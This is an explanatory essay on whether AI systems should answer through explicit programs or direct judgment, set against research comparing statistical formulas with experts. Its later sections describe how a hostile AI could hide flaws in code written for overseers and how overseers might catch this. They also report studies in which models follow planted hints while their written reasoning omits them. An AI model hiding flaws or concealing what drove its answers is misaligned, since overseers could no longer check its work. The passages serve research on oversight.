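# When AI systems should answer through explicit programs rather than direct judgment

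## Two ways an AI system can answer a question

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. An AI system that runs on such a model can answer a question in two ways. The model can use direct judgment, producing the answer itself with or without written reasoning. Or it can give a program-mediated answer by writing a computer program, or calling an existing one, and reporting the program's output.

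Many current AI systems can answer a question either by running an explicit program or by judging directly, and often the model itself chooses. A prompt in *Recursive Language Models* (2025), for instance, encourages the model to run Python code but lets it answer straightforward factual questions without any. The choice matters little when someone wants to know the capital of Peru, but it matters more when the answer decides who gets a benefit, a loan or parole. People were debating how to make such decisions long before language models existed, and the psychologist Paul Meehl was already comparing experts with statistical formulas in 1954. The two main issues are which method is right more often and what each offers the people who have to check the system and correct its mistakes.

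### One family, one grant

In an invented example, a grant goes to households with an income under $30,000 plus $5,000 per child, unless their savings exceed $16,000. A family with two children, an income of $38,500 and savings of $12,000 applies. The grant office gives an AI system the rule and the figures and asks whether the family is eligible. This is close to real practice. The law professor Daniel Ho writes that understaffed US state agencies are experimenting with AI in benefits administration, and that one agency claims its system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules.

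The shortest useful reply is "eligible". It is correct, but it doesn't show how the model reached it. The model would have given the same reply if it had overlooked the savings limit, because this family's savings are below the limit.

The model could instead write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. It might write, "Two children add $10,000 to the base of $30,000, so the limit is $40,000, and $38,500 is below that. $12,000 is below the savings limit. The family is eligible." The office can check these steps, though they may not be the steps that produced the answer. This is still direct judgment, because the model does every sum and comparison itself.

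Or the model could write a program:

```python
def grant(income, children, savings):
    limit = 30000 + 5000 * children
    if income < limit and savings <= 16000:
        return "eligible"
    return "not eligible"
```

When a computer runs this with the family's figures, it computes a limit of $40,000 and returns "eligible".

All three answers agree, as they should on a case this easy, but they differ in what carried out the steps. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) splits answering into two stages. A generator writes a trace, in prose or in code, and an executor turns the trace into an answer. The language model executes the chain of thought, while the Python interpreter executes the program. A language model acting as executor yields a probability distribution over answers, so the same steps can end in different answers on different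 runs. The interpreter puts all the probability on whatever the code returns, even when the code is wrong.

In an arrangement between these two, a model writes the program above and then works through it line by line in its own text, without an interpreter. Tong and colleagues tested this alongside the other two. The transcript looks like a program-mediated answer because it contains code, but the model executed the program itself, so the answer is direct judgment written as code. Anyone reading such a transcript therefore needs to know whether an interpreter ran the code.

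### One-off and standing programs

When an interpreter does the computing, the model only has to turn the problem into code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes this point about program-aided language models, an early design of this type. Translating a question, a rule or a set of facts into a program is called formalization. In the grant program, "under" became `<` and "unless their savings exceed" became `<=`. If the model had used `<=` for the income test too, a household with an income of exactly $40,000 would wrongly qualify.

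The model may write a one-off program for this one family and then discard it, or the office may store a standing program and run it on every application. Both exist in practice. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI agents use code, lists both temporary tools and reusable skills among the things agents write for themselves. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a simple standing program, a ready-made Python script that extracts the form fields from a PDF. Anthropic's model Claude can run the script without first reading the script or the PDF.

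The distinction matters because only standing programs are consistent across cases, though people often credit programs in general with this consistency. Suppose the model writes a fresh program for each of a thousand families. Each program will run reliably, but some may use `<` and others `<=`, and some may count a nineteen-year-old as a child while others do not. Two identical families could then get different answers even though both programs ran without error. A standing program uses the same rules for every family, so if a rule is wrong, every family in the same position gets the same wrong answer.

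### Mechanical rules, actuarial rules and clinical judgment

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, sets out a few more terms from the older debate about experts and formulas. A mechanical rule is a fixed procedure that always turns the same inputs into the same answer. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, include regression formulas, actuarial tables, and any computer program with exactly reproducible output, even one without good statistics behind it. The grant program is a mechanical rule in this sense.

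An actuarial rule is a mechanical rule based on how often outcomes occurred in past cases. The grant program's rule is mechanical but not actuarial, like Recht's example of a tax credit that depends on a hard threshold, because it doesn't make a statistical prediction. The office could use an actuarial rule if it instead wanted to give the money to families who are likely to fall behind on their rent. It could look up what share of past applicants with similar income, savings and number of children fell behind, and pay the families whose group had a rate above 20%.

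That version can run correctly and still be wrong about a particular family, because the truth depends on what happens next year. For the original grant, the rule itself determines who is eligible, so if the interpreter runs the program correctly, a wrong answer must come from a mistranslation of the rule or from incorrect facts. Evidence that formulas predict well is therefore directly relevant to the rent version but only indirectly relevant to the original.

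Clinical judgment is an expert's informal weighing of the facts of a case. The term comes from psychology and medicine, but it also applies to parole boards and benefits caseworkers. According to Recht, Meehl deliberately defined it loosely, as whatever goes on in a specialist's head. A language model that reads a file and replies "eligible" does something outwardly similar, but whether its judgment has the same strengths and weaknesses as a caseworker's is an empirical question.

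### A loan from a relative

Suppose that an aunt gave the family $2,000 last spring, and that neither of the figures above includes it. The family calls it a loan. If the money counts as income, the family's income is $40,500 and the office must refuse the grant. If it doesn't, their income stays at $38,500 and they qualify. The program can't decide whether the money counts, because it accepts only one number for income and someone has to choose which number to enter.

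US officials face this question in Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for elderly and disabled people with little money. Borrowed money does not count as income because the borrower has to pay it back (Social Security Administration, 2003), but if the loan is not genuine, the cash does count. The Social Security Administration's *Cash Loans* (2024) sets five conditions for a genuine loan between relatives or friends. The agreement must be enforceable under state law, and it must already have been in force when the money changed hands. Both sides must acknowledge a duty to repay. There must be a repayment plan, and it must be feasible given the size of the loan and the borrower's income, resources and living expenses.

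In two of the agency's own examples, the applicants tell nearly the same story, but their relatives' answers lead to different outcomes. In the first, an applicant gets $200 a month from an adult child and wants to repay it out of future benefits. When the office asks, the child says they would like the money back but do not require it, so there is no loan. In the second, a parent pays an applicant's rent of $300 a month. This applicant also hopes to repay out of future benefits, but applicant and parent both confirm that the money is owed whether or not the applicant's finances improve, so the official accepts the loan as genuine.

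The agency's five conditions resemble a program, because the answer is no unless all of them hold. A programmer could add them to the grant code in a few minutes, but the new code would need an input such as `plan_is_feasible`, and a person or a model would still have to look at the family's circumstances and judge whether it is true or false.

So a program-mediated answer still involves judgment, which can enter at several points. One is writing the program. Whoever writes the grant code has to decide whether "income" covers loans, and if they never think about loans, the code will still either count them or leave them out. The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron argues in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers routinely change the substance of rules when they translate them into code, usually without meaning to make policy. Supplying the inputs also takes judgment, as with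 the aunt's $2,000. After the program returns its answer, someone may have to decide whether to let it stand. For example, an insurer might pay the family $3,000 to replace a burnt kitchen, and the program, correctly following the letter of the rule, might count the payment as income and return "not eligible". If a caseworker with the authority to do so set that answer aside in this one case, that would be an override.

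A person or a language model could write the program, fill in its inputs or have the power to overrule it. We therefore learn fairly little from hearing that "a program decided" unless we also know who or what had each of these roles.

### Explicit does not mean readable

The grant program is five lines long, and anyone who can follow the English rule can follow the code with a little help. Real benefit rules run to many pages, with exceptions to exceptions, and a faithful program for them would be long too. A person could read every line but couldn't hold the whole program in mind. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, proposes a strict test of transparency: a person must be able to take the inputs and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. The five-line program passes easily, but Lipton argues that rule-based systems do not pass merely because they consist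 of rules, and that an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

A neural network is a computation, but it is not an explicit program in the sense used here. The computer combines input numbers with the network's learned weights to produce output numbers. With random sampling switched off and the hardware behaving identically, the same input gives the same output, so a network can meet the definition of a mechanical rule, and Recht treats machine learning as the modern form of actuarial prediction. But no line in a network stands for "$5,000 per child", so an official who wants to raise the figure to $6,000 has nothing to edit. Lipton calls the missing property decomposability, which means that each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Fu and colleagues draw the same boundary, counting scripts, tests and formal specifications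 as code but not a model's internal reasoning.

Wrapping a model in code therefore doesn't necessarily replace the model's judgment. For example, a Python script that only sends the family's file to a language model and prints the reply is a program, but the answer still comes from the model's judgment.

### What an overseer may want

An overseer is a person or institution responsible for checking, correcting or contesting an AI system's answers. In the grant case, overseers could include the office manager, an auditor, a court, or an adviser who helps families apply, and they do not all need the same thing.

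The adviser mostly wants to predict answers. Before a parent accepts extra shifts, it helps to know that the grant disappears at $40,000 of income. An auditor wants to find errors, which means tracing a wrong answer to the misread rule, mistyped savings figure or override that caused it.

The code may be of little use to a family that wants to contest the office's decision to turn it down. In a recent European case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment, and the customer asked for an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision, and that merely handing over an algorithm is not intelligible enough. The court suggested that it could help to say how far different data would have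 changed the result. The office could tell the family with the aunt that it counted her $2,000 as income and that the family would have qualified with an income just over $500 lower, which would give the family something specific to dispute.

Finally, an overseer who has found one error may want to correct all similar cases at once. Citron points out that a distorted rule in an automated system can affect large numbers of people. With a standing program, the office can correct all the affected cases by fixing the line that miscounts loans and rerunning the stored applications, provided it kept the inputs and recorded which sums were loans. If a model judged each application directly, or wrote a new program each time, there is no shared line to fix, and the office has to recheck the files some other way.

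Meeting one of these wants can leave another unmet. A program of 50,000 lines may be easy to correct for every case at once but useless to a family as an explanation. A clear paragraph of reasoning may give one family all it needs for an appeal without helping the auditor predict the next thousand cases.

There are roughly three views on how AI systems should answer questions. The first is that they should use explicit programs wherever possible, because programs can treat like cases alike and people can inspect them. The second is that the model should judge directly, because real cases contain facts that no programmer foresaw. The third is that systems should combine the two, as *RunAgent* (2026) does by preferring Python for the algorithmic steps of a plan and a language model for the steps that call for language or creativity.

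## Why statistical formulas predict better than experts

Much of the case for explicit programs comes from research on people. Since the 1920s, psychologists and sociologists have compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, and the experts have rarely been more accurate.

### Meehl's question

According to Recht, Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared the accuracy of actuarial rules and clinical judgment only on problems with few possible outcomes and a fixed set of data, such as predicting whether a prisoner will violate parole. Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions, such as what is troubling a patient.

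The dispute is about how to combine facts, which can come from any source, including an expert's impressions. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 study by Wittman, who built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some items were impressionistic, such as whether a patient's character was more "anal" or "oral" in Freud's sense, and Wittman set the weights by judgment. Among the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale's predictions were right for 90% and the psychiatric staff's for 52%. Psychiatrists could evidently make useful observations but predict less accurately from them than the scale did.

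### Burgess's parole score

The oldest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess, working with the Illinois parole board, listed 21 factors that might help predict whether a released man would reoffend, such as his age, the type of offense, and whether he had ever held a job. Each factor scored 1 if favorable and 0 if not, and a man's score was the sum. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favorable factors, one committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

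Two prison psychiatrists also made predictions, but they could answer "uncertain". Their predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 85% and 80% of the time, and their predictions of a violation only 30% and 51%. Sources differ on how Burgess's score did on the same test. Meehl's book, as quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, gives 76% for predicted successes and 69% for predicted violations. Recht, using a cut-off of ten favorable factors, gives 86% and 51%. By Meehl's figures, the psychiatrists were slightly better than the score at predicting successes and much worse at predicting violations. By Recht's, the score did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each. The score produced a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists skipped an unknown number of cases, presumably the hardest.

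By 1954 Meehl had found 16 to 20 studies comparing formulas with experts, depending on how strictly one counted. The formula roughly matched or beat the experts in all but one, and Grove and Meehl later reclassified that one as a tie because its statistics were inflated.

One of these studies followed 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk put each student's high-school rank and aptitude-test score into an equation. The university's counselors had those two numbers and several other test scores, an eight-page form and an interview. For the men, the clerk's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with their actual grades, compared with 0.35 for the counselors' predictions. (A correlation of 1 means predictions and outcomes line up perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) For the women, the correlation was 0.70 for the clerk and 0.69 for the counselors.

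Meehl drew cautious conclusions from these studies. They covered little beyond success in training, reoffending and recovery from psychosis, and they contained so little information about the experts' skill that Meehl called the clinician "a shadowy figure".

### How often the formula wins

Much larger reviews followed. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined 136 studies of health and human behavior, including studies of medical diagnosis, business failure and survival in air crew training. The experts had at least as much information as the formula in every study, and more in most. A study counted as a clear win for the formula or the experts if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. A second meta-analysis, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, had similar results in the 48 comparisons that Recht reports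 from it.

| Meta-analysis | Formula clearly better | About equal | Expert clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues (136 studies) | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues (48 comparisons) | 52% | 38% | 10% |

Formulas usually match or beat experts, but the typical gap is modest. Grove and colleagues found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on how they ran the analysis, formulas clearly won 33% to 47% of the studies, experts clearly won 6% to 16%, and the rest were roughly ties. Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta-analyses reveal about the comparison of structured professional judgment* reports that Ægisdóttir and colleagues found an average advantage of 13%, rising to 17% for predictions of violent or criminal behavior.

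When a formula and an expert predict equally well, Grove and Meehl prefer the formula because it usually costs less. Meehl estimated that a case conference at the Veterans Administration cost at least 12 times as much as paying a supervised clerk to apply a formula. But their article also describes a case where the clinician was cheaper. A commercial service charged about $30 to interpret one personality-test profile by computer, while a clinician earning $30 an hour usually needed only 10 to 40 minutes. So when the two methods are equally accurate, the choice should depend on which costs less for the particular task.

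Formulas that beat experts are often poor predictors themselves. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe a study of 743 parole decisions in Pennsylvania in the late 1970s. Interviewers rated each prisoner's prospects, and the board followed their recommendation in every case but one. Within a year about a quarter of the parolees had failed, for example by absconding or committing a crime. The interviewers' ratings were nearly useless for predicting failure, with correlations of at most 0.06. A formula that used only the type of offense, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules reached 0.22, which is clearly better but accounts for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes.

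### A copy that beats the original

Formulas predict better than experts partly because statisticians find better weights than experts carry in their heads. A 1970 study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg points to another reason. Goldberg used the judgments of 29 clinicians who had read patients' profiles from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, and rated each patient as more likely psychotic or more likely neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a linear model, which multiplies each questionnaire score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Goldberg fitted the model to predict the clinician's ratings, without using the patients' real diagnoses.

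Grove and Meehl report that each of the 29 models predicted the real diagnoses more accurately than the clinician it imitated. The gain was small, but it appeared again in 15 studies of various tasks.

A model of the clinicians' judgments can predict better than the clinicians themselves because they did not apply their own weights consistently. If a clinician rates a profile 6 on Monday and would have rated the same profile 8 on Thursday, the difference has nothing to do with the patient. Fitting a model to hundreds of ratings averages out most of this inconsistency and keeps the clinician's usual weights.

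### The lens model equation

In the 1960s, psychologists worked out an equation that separates this inconsistency from other sources of error. They call it the lens model equation because the judge sees the outcome only through the facts in the file.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a caseworker in the grant office reads each family's income, savings and number of children and predicts how many months' rent the family will miss next year. A statistician fits two linear models to the same files. One predicts the months that families actually missed, and the other predicts the caseworker's predictions. The equation is then

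$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r_a$ is achievement, the correlation between the caseworker's predictions and what happened.
- $R_e$ is environmental predictability, the correlation between the best linear model of the outcome and the outcome itself. It falls short of 1 because people lose jobs and fall ill in ways that no file could show.
- $R_s$ is consistency, the correlation between the linear model of the caseworker and the caseworker's actual predictions.
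- $G$ is matching, the correlation between the two models' predictions. It is high when the caseworker gives each fact roughly the weight it deserves.
- $C$ is unmodelled skill, the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained. It is positive if the caseworker tends to depart from their usual pattern in the right direction.

Suppose predictability is 0.6, matching is 0.8, consistency is 0.7 and unmodelled skill is zero. The caseworker's predictions then have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.336 with the rent that families miss. The linear model of the caseworker has the same matching but a consistency of 1, so its correlation with the outcome is 0.6 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.48. The best linear model of the outcome has a correlation of 0.6. The caseworker's correlation is 0.264 lower, of which 0.144 comes from inconsistency and 0.12 from imperfect weights.

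An expert's intuition would show up in the second half of the equation. With these numbers, the caseworker would need unmodelled skill of about 0.25 to beat their own linear model and about 0.46 to beat the best linear model. That skill might come from noticing that low savings matter more in large families, or from spotting a rare decisive fact, such as a broken leg that keeps a regular filmgoer at home.

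Dawes and colleagues report that researchers consistently fail to find evidence that experts' intuition, or feel for patterns, makes their predictions more accurate. When researchers remove the part of an expert's judgment that a linear model captures, they are left with random noise and a stable remainder that presumably reflects this intuition. The stable remainder is unrelated to accuracy. Experts also did worse than the formula when they could see its prediction and adjust it, in the few settings where researchers had tried this by 1993.

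### Why the exact weights matter so little

In the invented example, imperfect weights hurt the caseworker's predictions almost as much as inconsistency did. But a formula can usually predict well without a great deal of data to set its weights. Robyn Dawes studied linear models whose weights had not been fitted to the outcomes, first with Bernard Corrigan in 1974 and then in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979). Equal weights and random weights both did well, as long as each fact counted in the right direction. Random weights did about as well as the models of judges, which makes Goldberg's result a little less remarkable. Grove and Meehl concede that nobody knows whether Goldberg's 29 models would have beaten a plain unweighted sum.

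An invented example shows why. Take two facts on the same scale with a correlation of 0.5 between them, and suppose the ideal formula gives the first a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1. A formula that simply adds them has a correlation of 0.98 with the ideal one. If the ideal formula's correlation with the outcome is 0.6, the simple sum's is 0.59. But subtracting the second fact instead of adding it lowers the correlation with the outcome to about 0.11.

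This method works best when the facts tend to be correlated, as they do in many of these problems. Dawes and colleagues cite past arrests and breaches of prison rules, both of which partly reflect poor impulse control. The method works less well when a fact's correct weight has the opposite sign from that fact's own correlation with the outcome. This can happen, but they say it is not typical of the problems in this literature.

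Fitted weights still help somewhat. In the data from the 136 studies, Grove and Meehl found that weighted linear formulas did best and plain sums of raw scores did less well. But an office with no records of past cases could still write a usable rule if it knew which facts mattered and in which direction. Burgess's parole score, with its 21 ones and zeros, was a rule of this kind.

### Why experience helps so little

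Dawes, Faust and Meehl gave their account of experts' errors in a 1989 *Science* article and returned to it in the 1993 chapter. One reason they give is that outcomes depend heavily on things nobody can know in advance, such as which old friends a parolee meets in the first few days out of prison. People handle this unpredictability badly. A regression includes an error term that accounts for the unknown influences, but someone who predicts by telling a causal story about the parolee has to guess how each one will turn out.

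Experts also get poor feedback. Few clinical psychologists find out how their clients' lives went years later. Those who do often have no written record of what they predicted, and they come to believe they knew the outcome all along. Once a parolee has reoffended, it's easy to find the bad influence or lost job that led up to it, and the explanation may be correct. But it's easy to overlook the parolees with the same bad influences and lost jobs who stayed out of trouble. A psychologist can therefore become good at explaining outcomes without getting better at predicting them.

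Lack of feedback does not fully explain why experts predict less well than formulas. In 1965, Goldberg told judges immediately whether they were right on each of 861 trials, and they still did not come close to matching a formula with four equally weighted variables. Across studies, Grove and Meehl conclude that feedback sometimes brings weaker clinicians closer to the level of better ones, but does not make the better ones more accurate than the formula. Even a clinician who has learned the right lesson may forget to apply it to the next patient, whereas a statistician has to add it to the formula only once.

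Professional experience improves accuracy only slightly. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* combined 75 studies covering 4,607 clinicians and found that those with more experience were more accurate by only 0.12 of a standard deviation.

Experts can still contribute by judging the individual factors that a formula combines. In a 1972 study that Dawes and colleagues describe, pathologists looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then usually fatal. They rated each slide on nine features and also rated its overall severity. The overall rating had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine ratings modestly predicted survival. The pathologists could recognize features that helped predict survival, but they lost most of that information when they combined the features in their heads.

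### Where experts do as well or better

Experts often predict as well as formulas, so it would be useful to know where they predict better. Grove and Meehl found no pattern, by field or by type of expert, in the eight studies out of 136 that favored the expert. They attributed these eight results to a mixture of chance and the extra information the experts had.

Medicine may be an exception. Dawes and colleagues mention two studies from 1989 in which doctors beat a formula. One compared an intensive-care doctor with APACHE-II, a scoring system for critically ill patients, and the other compared doctors' diagnoses with a calculation using Bayes' theorem. In both, the doctors had seen the patients, so they may have noticed useful signs that the formula left out. Dawes and colleagues thought that a formula including those signs might match or beat the doctors. A footnote to their chapter reports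 that the newer APACHE-III had already done so at predicting survival in intensive care.

Later evidence from intensive care favors experts over formulas. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) combined 12 observational studies of predictions from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. It compared physicians with scoring systems by their diagnostic odds ratios, meaning the odds that a patient who died had been predicted to die, divided by the same odds for a patient who survived. The physicians' ratio was 1.92 times that of the scoring systems (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.08), though both were only moderately accurate. The physicians' advantage may well come from information that a better formula could also use. But a hospital has to choose between its doctors and the scoring systems that exist, and on this evidence it should have trusted the doctors.

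Similarly, for business forecasting, Blattberg and Hoch recommended "50% model and 50% manager" in 1990, because the managers knew things about their markets that the models did not. By contrast, loan officers in a 1976 study had only financial statements to go on when they judged which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 82% for a formula.

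### Objections and replies

The experts in these studies may have been working under unusual conditions. In *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), the statistician Cosma Shalizi contrasts the findings with other research in which people often judge very well, using quick rules of thumb on the kinds of problems they normally meet. Shalizi considers several ways to reconcile the two, including that the comparisons may not reflect natural clinical work, but doesn't settle on any of them.

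In some of the comparisons, though, the experts were doing their ordinary jobs. These experts included the Pennsylvania interviewers and an admissions committee for graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon, which Dawes studied in 1971. The committee predicted applicants' success less well than single figures such as their grade-point average, though it had far more information. Dawes also worked out a cut-off that would have removed 55% of the applicants the committee rejected and none of those it accepted. The next year Dawes told the committee that it would see only applicants above the cut-off, but secretly included those below it who seemed to have some special strength. Nobody noticed, and the committee rated none of these applicants highly enough to give them a chance of admission. This shows that the cut-off could replace the committee in rejecting applicants, but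 not that the rejected applicants would have done badly.

An average can also hide a few excellent experts. In one of the studies in Meehl's book, 14 counselors predicted the grades of 543 first-year students. Eleven were less accurate than the equation, and the other three were more accurate, but not significantly. Meehl pointed out that the best expert in such a group may just be the luckiest, and that the only way to find out is to follow the same people over time.

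The objection that experts' decisions change the outcomes used to score them is harder to answer. If the staff of a psychiatric ward predict that a patient will become violent and take precautions, the patient may stay calm, and the correct prediction will count as a mistake. Dawes and colleagues reply that critics need a new explanation of this kind for each study and rarely have data to support it. That's a reasonable defense of the literature as a whole, but a weaker defense of any single study. The Pennsylvania board refused parole in about 15% of its decisions, and nobody could observe what those prisoners would have done if released. If the interviewers had correctly identified the worst risks, their ratings would look less accurate than they were.

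Critics also say that nobody has defined the population of prediction problems that these studies sample, so even a long run of wins for formulas can't establish a general rule. Defenders reply that researchers have looked hard for exceptions. According to Grove and Meehl, many of those researchers, including Meehl, hoped the clinicians would win. This reply seems persuasive for predictions with a few possible outcomes and a file of recorded facts. It tells us much less about other kinds of judgment, because researchers could compare formulas with experts only on problems that someone had already put in that form.

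A formula developed in one place or decade may fail in another, and Grove and Meehl accept that someone should recheck it from time to time. This mostly means counting its hits and misses on cases that the clinic handles anyway. They add that clinicians also learned their habits somewhere else, on other patients. A formula can also combine local data with data from other places. In 1980 Donald Rubin analyzed predictions of students' performance at 82 law schools from their college grades and admission-test scores. He moved each school's weights part of the way toward the average for all schools, and the resulting formulas generally predicted better than either the school's own weights from the year before or the overall average.

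Grove and Meehl argue that statistics about groups should guide decisions about individuals, though many practitioners object that they deal with one person, not a group. Grove and Meehl ask the reader to imagine a physician who recommends an operation but won't give its success rate because "you are unique". Nobody would accept that answer, since the rate is the best guide the patient has. (Recht objects instead that scoring predictions by their average all but guarantees that a statistical rule will win.) But Grove and Meehl acknowledge that choosing the group is difficult. Meehl was 75 when they wrote, and an actuary could look up the death rate for white men of that age. The actuary would raise the estimate on learning that Meehl had a damaged heart valve, then lower it on learning that he walked five miles a day. Each rate is correct for its own group. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024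 groups, most of them too small to give a stable rate, so someone has to judge when to stop adding facts.

The legal scholar Sonja Starr raised a further problem in 2014, which Shalizi considers the strongest part of Starr's critique of risk scores in sentencing. A formula may predict how likely someone is to reoffend under current conditions, but a judge choosing a sentence needs to know how the sentence would change that likelihood. Grove and Meehl had answered a related complaint, that clinicians want to change behavior and not just predict it, by pointing out that choosing a treatment already involves predicting its effect. That is true, but most of these formulas don't predict the effect of a treatment. In the grant office, a formula that finds the families most likely to miss their rent may not find the families who would pay it only if they received a grant, because some would miss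 it even with the money.

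## What an overseer can check when a program gives the answer

An explicit program can be useful even when it is no more accurate than direct judgment, because people can check it in ways they can't check a judgment. Suppose an official doubts a model's reply that a family is eligible for a grant. The official can ask for the model's reasons, but then has to decide whether to believe them. If a program decides eligibility instead, the official can read it, try it on other families and compare the results with the written rule. How much this helps depends on whether the program really accounts for the answer and whether people find the mistakes in it.

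### Asking for a program instead of an answer

Checking matters most when overseers can't tell whether an AI system is trying to help them. A system that knows far more than its overseers about a subject could make a bad recommendation sound excellent, and they might never find out. Some AI safety researchers have therefore proposed asking such a system for a program that finds answers instead of the answers themselves. In chess, for example, overseers would ask for a program that looks for good moves, then read its code and play it against other programs.

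Under this proposal, the program should be specialized, accepting one kind of question in a fixed format and able to do little else. It should also be transparent, or as easy to understand as a program for that task can be. Any neural network it needs should have a narrow job and little influence on the rest of the program. People should be able to verify what the program does using tests, real-world data or mathematical proof.

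A hostile system could still hide something in a program that passes its tests. Supporters of the proposal accept this and suggest ways to make hiding harder. One is to require general methods. A calculator with separate circuitry for 237 + 418 would be suspicious, and so would a grant program with a special line for one postcode. Overseers could also ask several independently built systems to write the same program and compare their outputs, because different systems are unlikely to hide the same flaw in the same place. Or one system could describe the code in English and another could write new code from the description, and any difference between the two programs would need explaining.

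A very capable system should also be able to write unusually clear code, so supporters say that code nobody can follow is a reason for suspicion. This inference holds only if a clear program for the task exists. Nobody has written a short, readable program that recognizes dogs in photographs, and nobody knows whether one is possible. An honest system might have to deliver a neural network instead.

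A related proposal for the AI systems that companies build today is that developers should build "cognitive software". This software would do tasks that a manager could explain to an intern on a sheet of paper but that programmers can't yet write as ordinary code. Developers would use as much ordinary code as possible, give the language model small, well-defined jobs, and test each part separately. They can't test a neural network this way, and fixing one failure in it may cause others that they can't predict.

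Supporters of cognitive software also care about who is responsible when something goes wrong. If an employee of a social media company adds a line of code that shows posts by an ethnic minority to fewer people, a court can find the line and the person who wrote it. A trained network can have the same effect without any such line, and perhaps without anyone having intended it.

Voyager, a 2023 system that plays Minecraft, stores what it learns as code that people can read. GPT-4 writes short JavaScript programs for tasks such as making a chest, and Voyager keeps the ones that work so that later programs can use them. The stored programs include one for catching exactly five fish and a second version of one for mining exactly five pieces of coal. Each is easy to read, but an overseer who had to check thousands of overlapping programs like these could easily miss an important one.

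Critics doubt that systems that answer through legible programs could compete. Developers have often given up legibility to gain capability, and a company that refuses to do so may fall behind unless governments restrain its rivals. But even an overseer willing to accept that disadvantage needs to know what they could learn from a legible program.

### What running the program guarantees

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) makes the clearest case for programs as explanations. A faithful explanation states what actually produced the answer, whereas a plausible one only sounds convincing. To make explanations faithful by construction, Lyu and colleagues had a language model translate each question into a program, which an interpreter or other solver ran to produce the answer.

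One of their examples is the question "Would a pear sink in water?" The model breaks it into two questions, about the densities of a pear and of water, and answers both from memory. It then writes the two densities and the condition for sinking in Datalog, a logic programming language. The solver compares the densities and returns the answer that the pear would not sink. Anyone who wants to know why can look at the two densities and the condition, because the solver used nothing else.

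With a chain of thought, the answer need not follow from the reasoning, because the model produces both. Lyu and colleagues reproduce a case from earlier work in which a model reasoned through a grade-school math problem and then answered "0", a number that appears nowhere in its reasoning.

Lyu and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation can still explain a wrong answer. If the model had written that a pear is twice as dense as water, the solver would have concluded that pears sink, and the program would have been a faithful explanation of that mistake. The program would still be useful to an overseer, who could see the wrong density and look up the right one.

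*Logic-LM* (2023) describes a similar method for logic puzzles, but guarantees faithful reasoning only when the model has formulated the problem correctly. This is a slightly different idea of faithfulness, because a program always shows how it reached its output, even if the model mistranslated the question and the program answered a different one. Researchers are still working on this weakness. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) passes the translated problem to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The method also uses a looser kind of logic for cases where the model translates badly or the conditions don't determine a single answer.

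The guarantee also covers only the code. The programs in Lyu and colleagues' method mix code with English comments, partly so that people who can't program can follow the reasoning. But in the main experiments, nothing forced the comments to match the code. A comment could read "leave out loans" next to a line that counts them. Someone who reads only the comments is therefore in much the same position as someone reading a chain of thought.

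### How often written reasoning omits what changed the answer

Researchers can measure some of this unfaithfulness by asking a model the same multiple-choice question twice, first normally and then with a hint that points to a wrong option. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favors that option. If the model switches to it, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

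*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chen and colleagues also studied training that rewarded models for final answers, which can teach a model to exploit hints. Models that had learned to exploit hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

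Young then ran a larger experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions on subjects from law to graduate-level physics. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong option that the hint suggested. Young had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the reasoning in each case and judge whether the first model had acknowledged relying on the hint. The models did so 70% of the time on average, ranging from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often than smaller ones.

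The results also depended heavily on the kind of hint and on how Young measured acknowledgment. For the second measure in the table, Young searched for words that signal acknowledgment and sent the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

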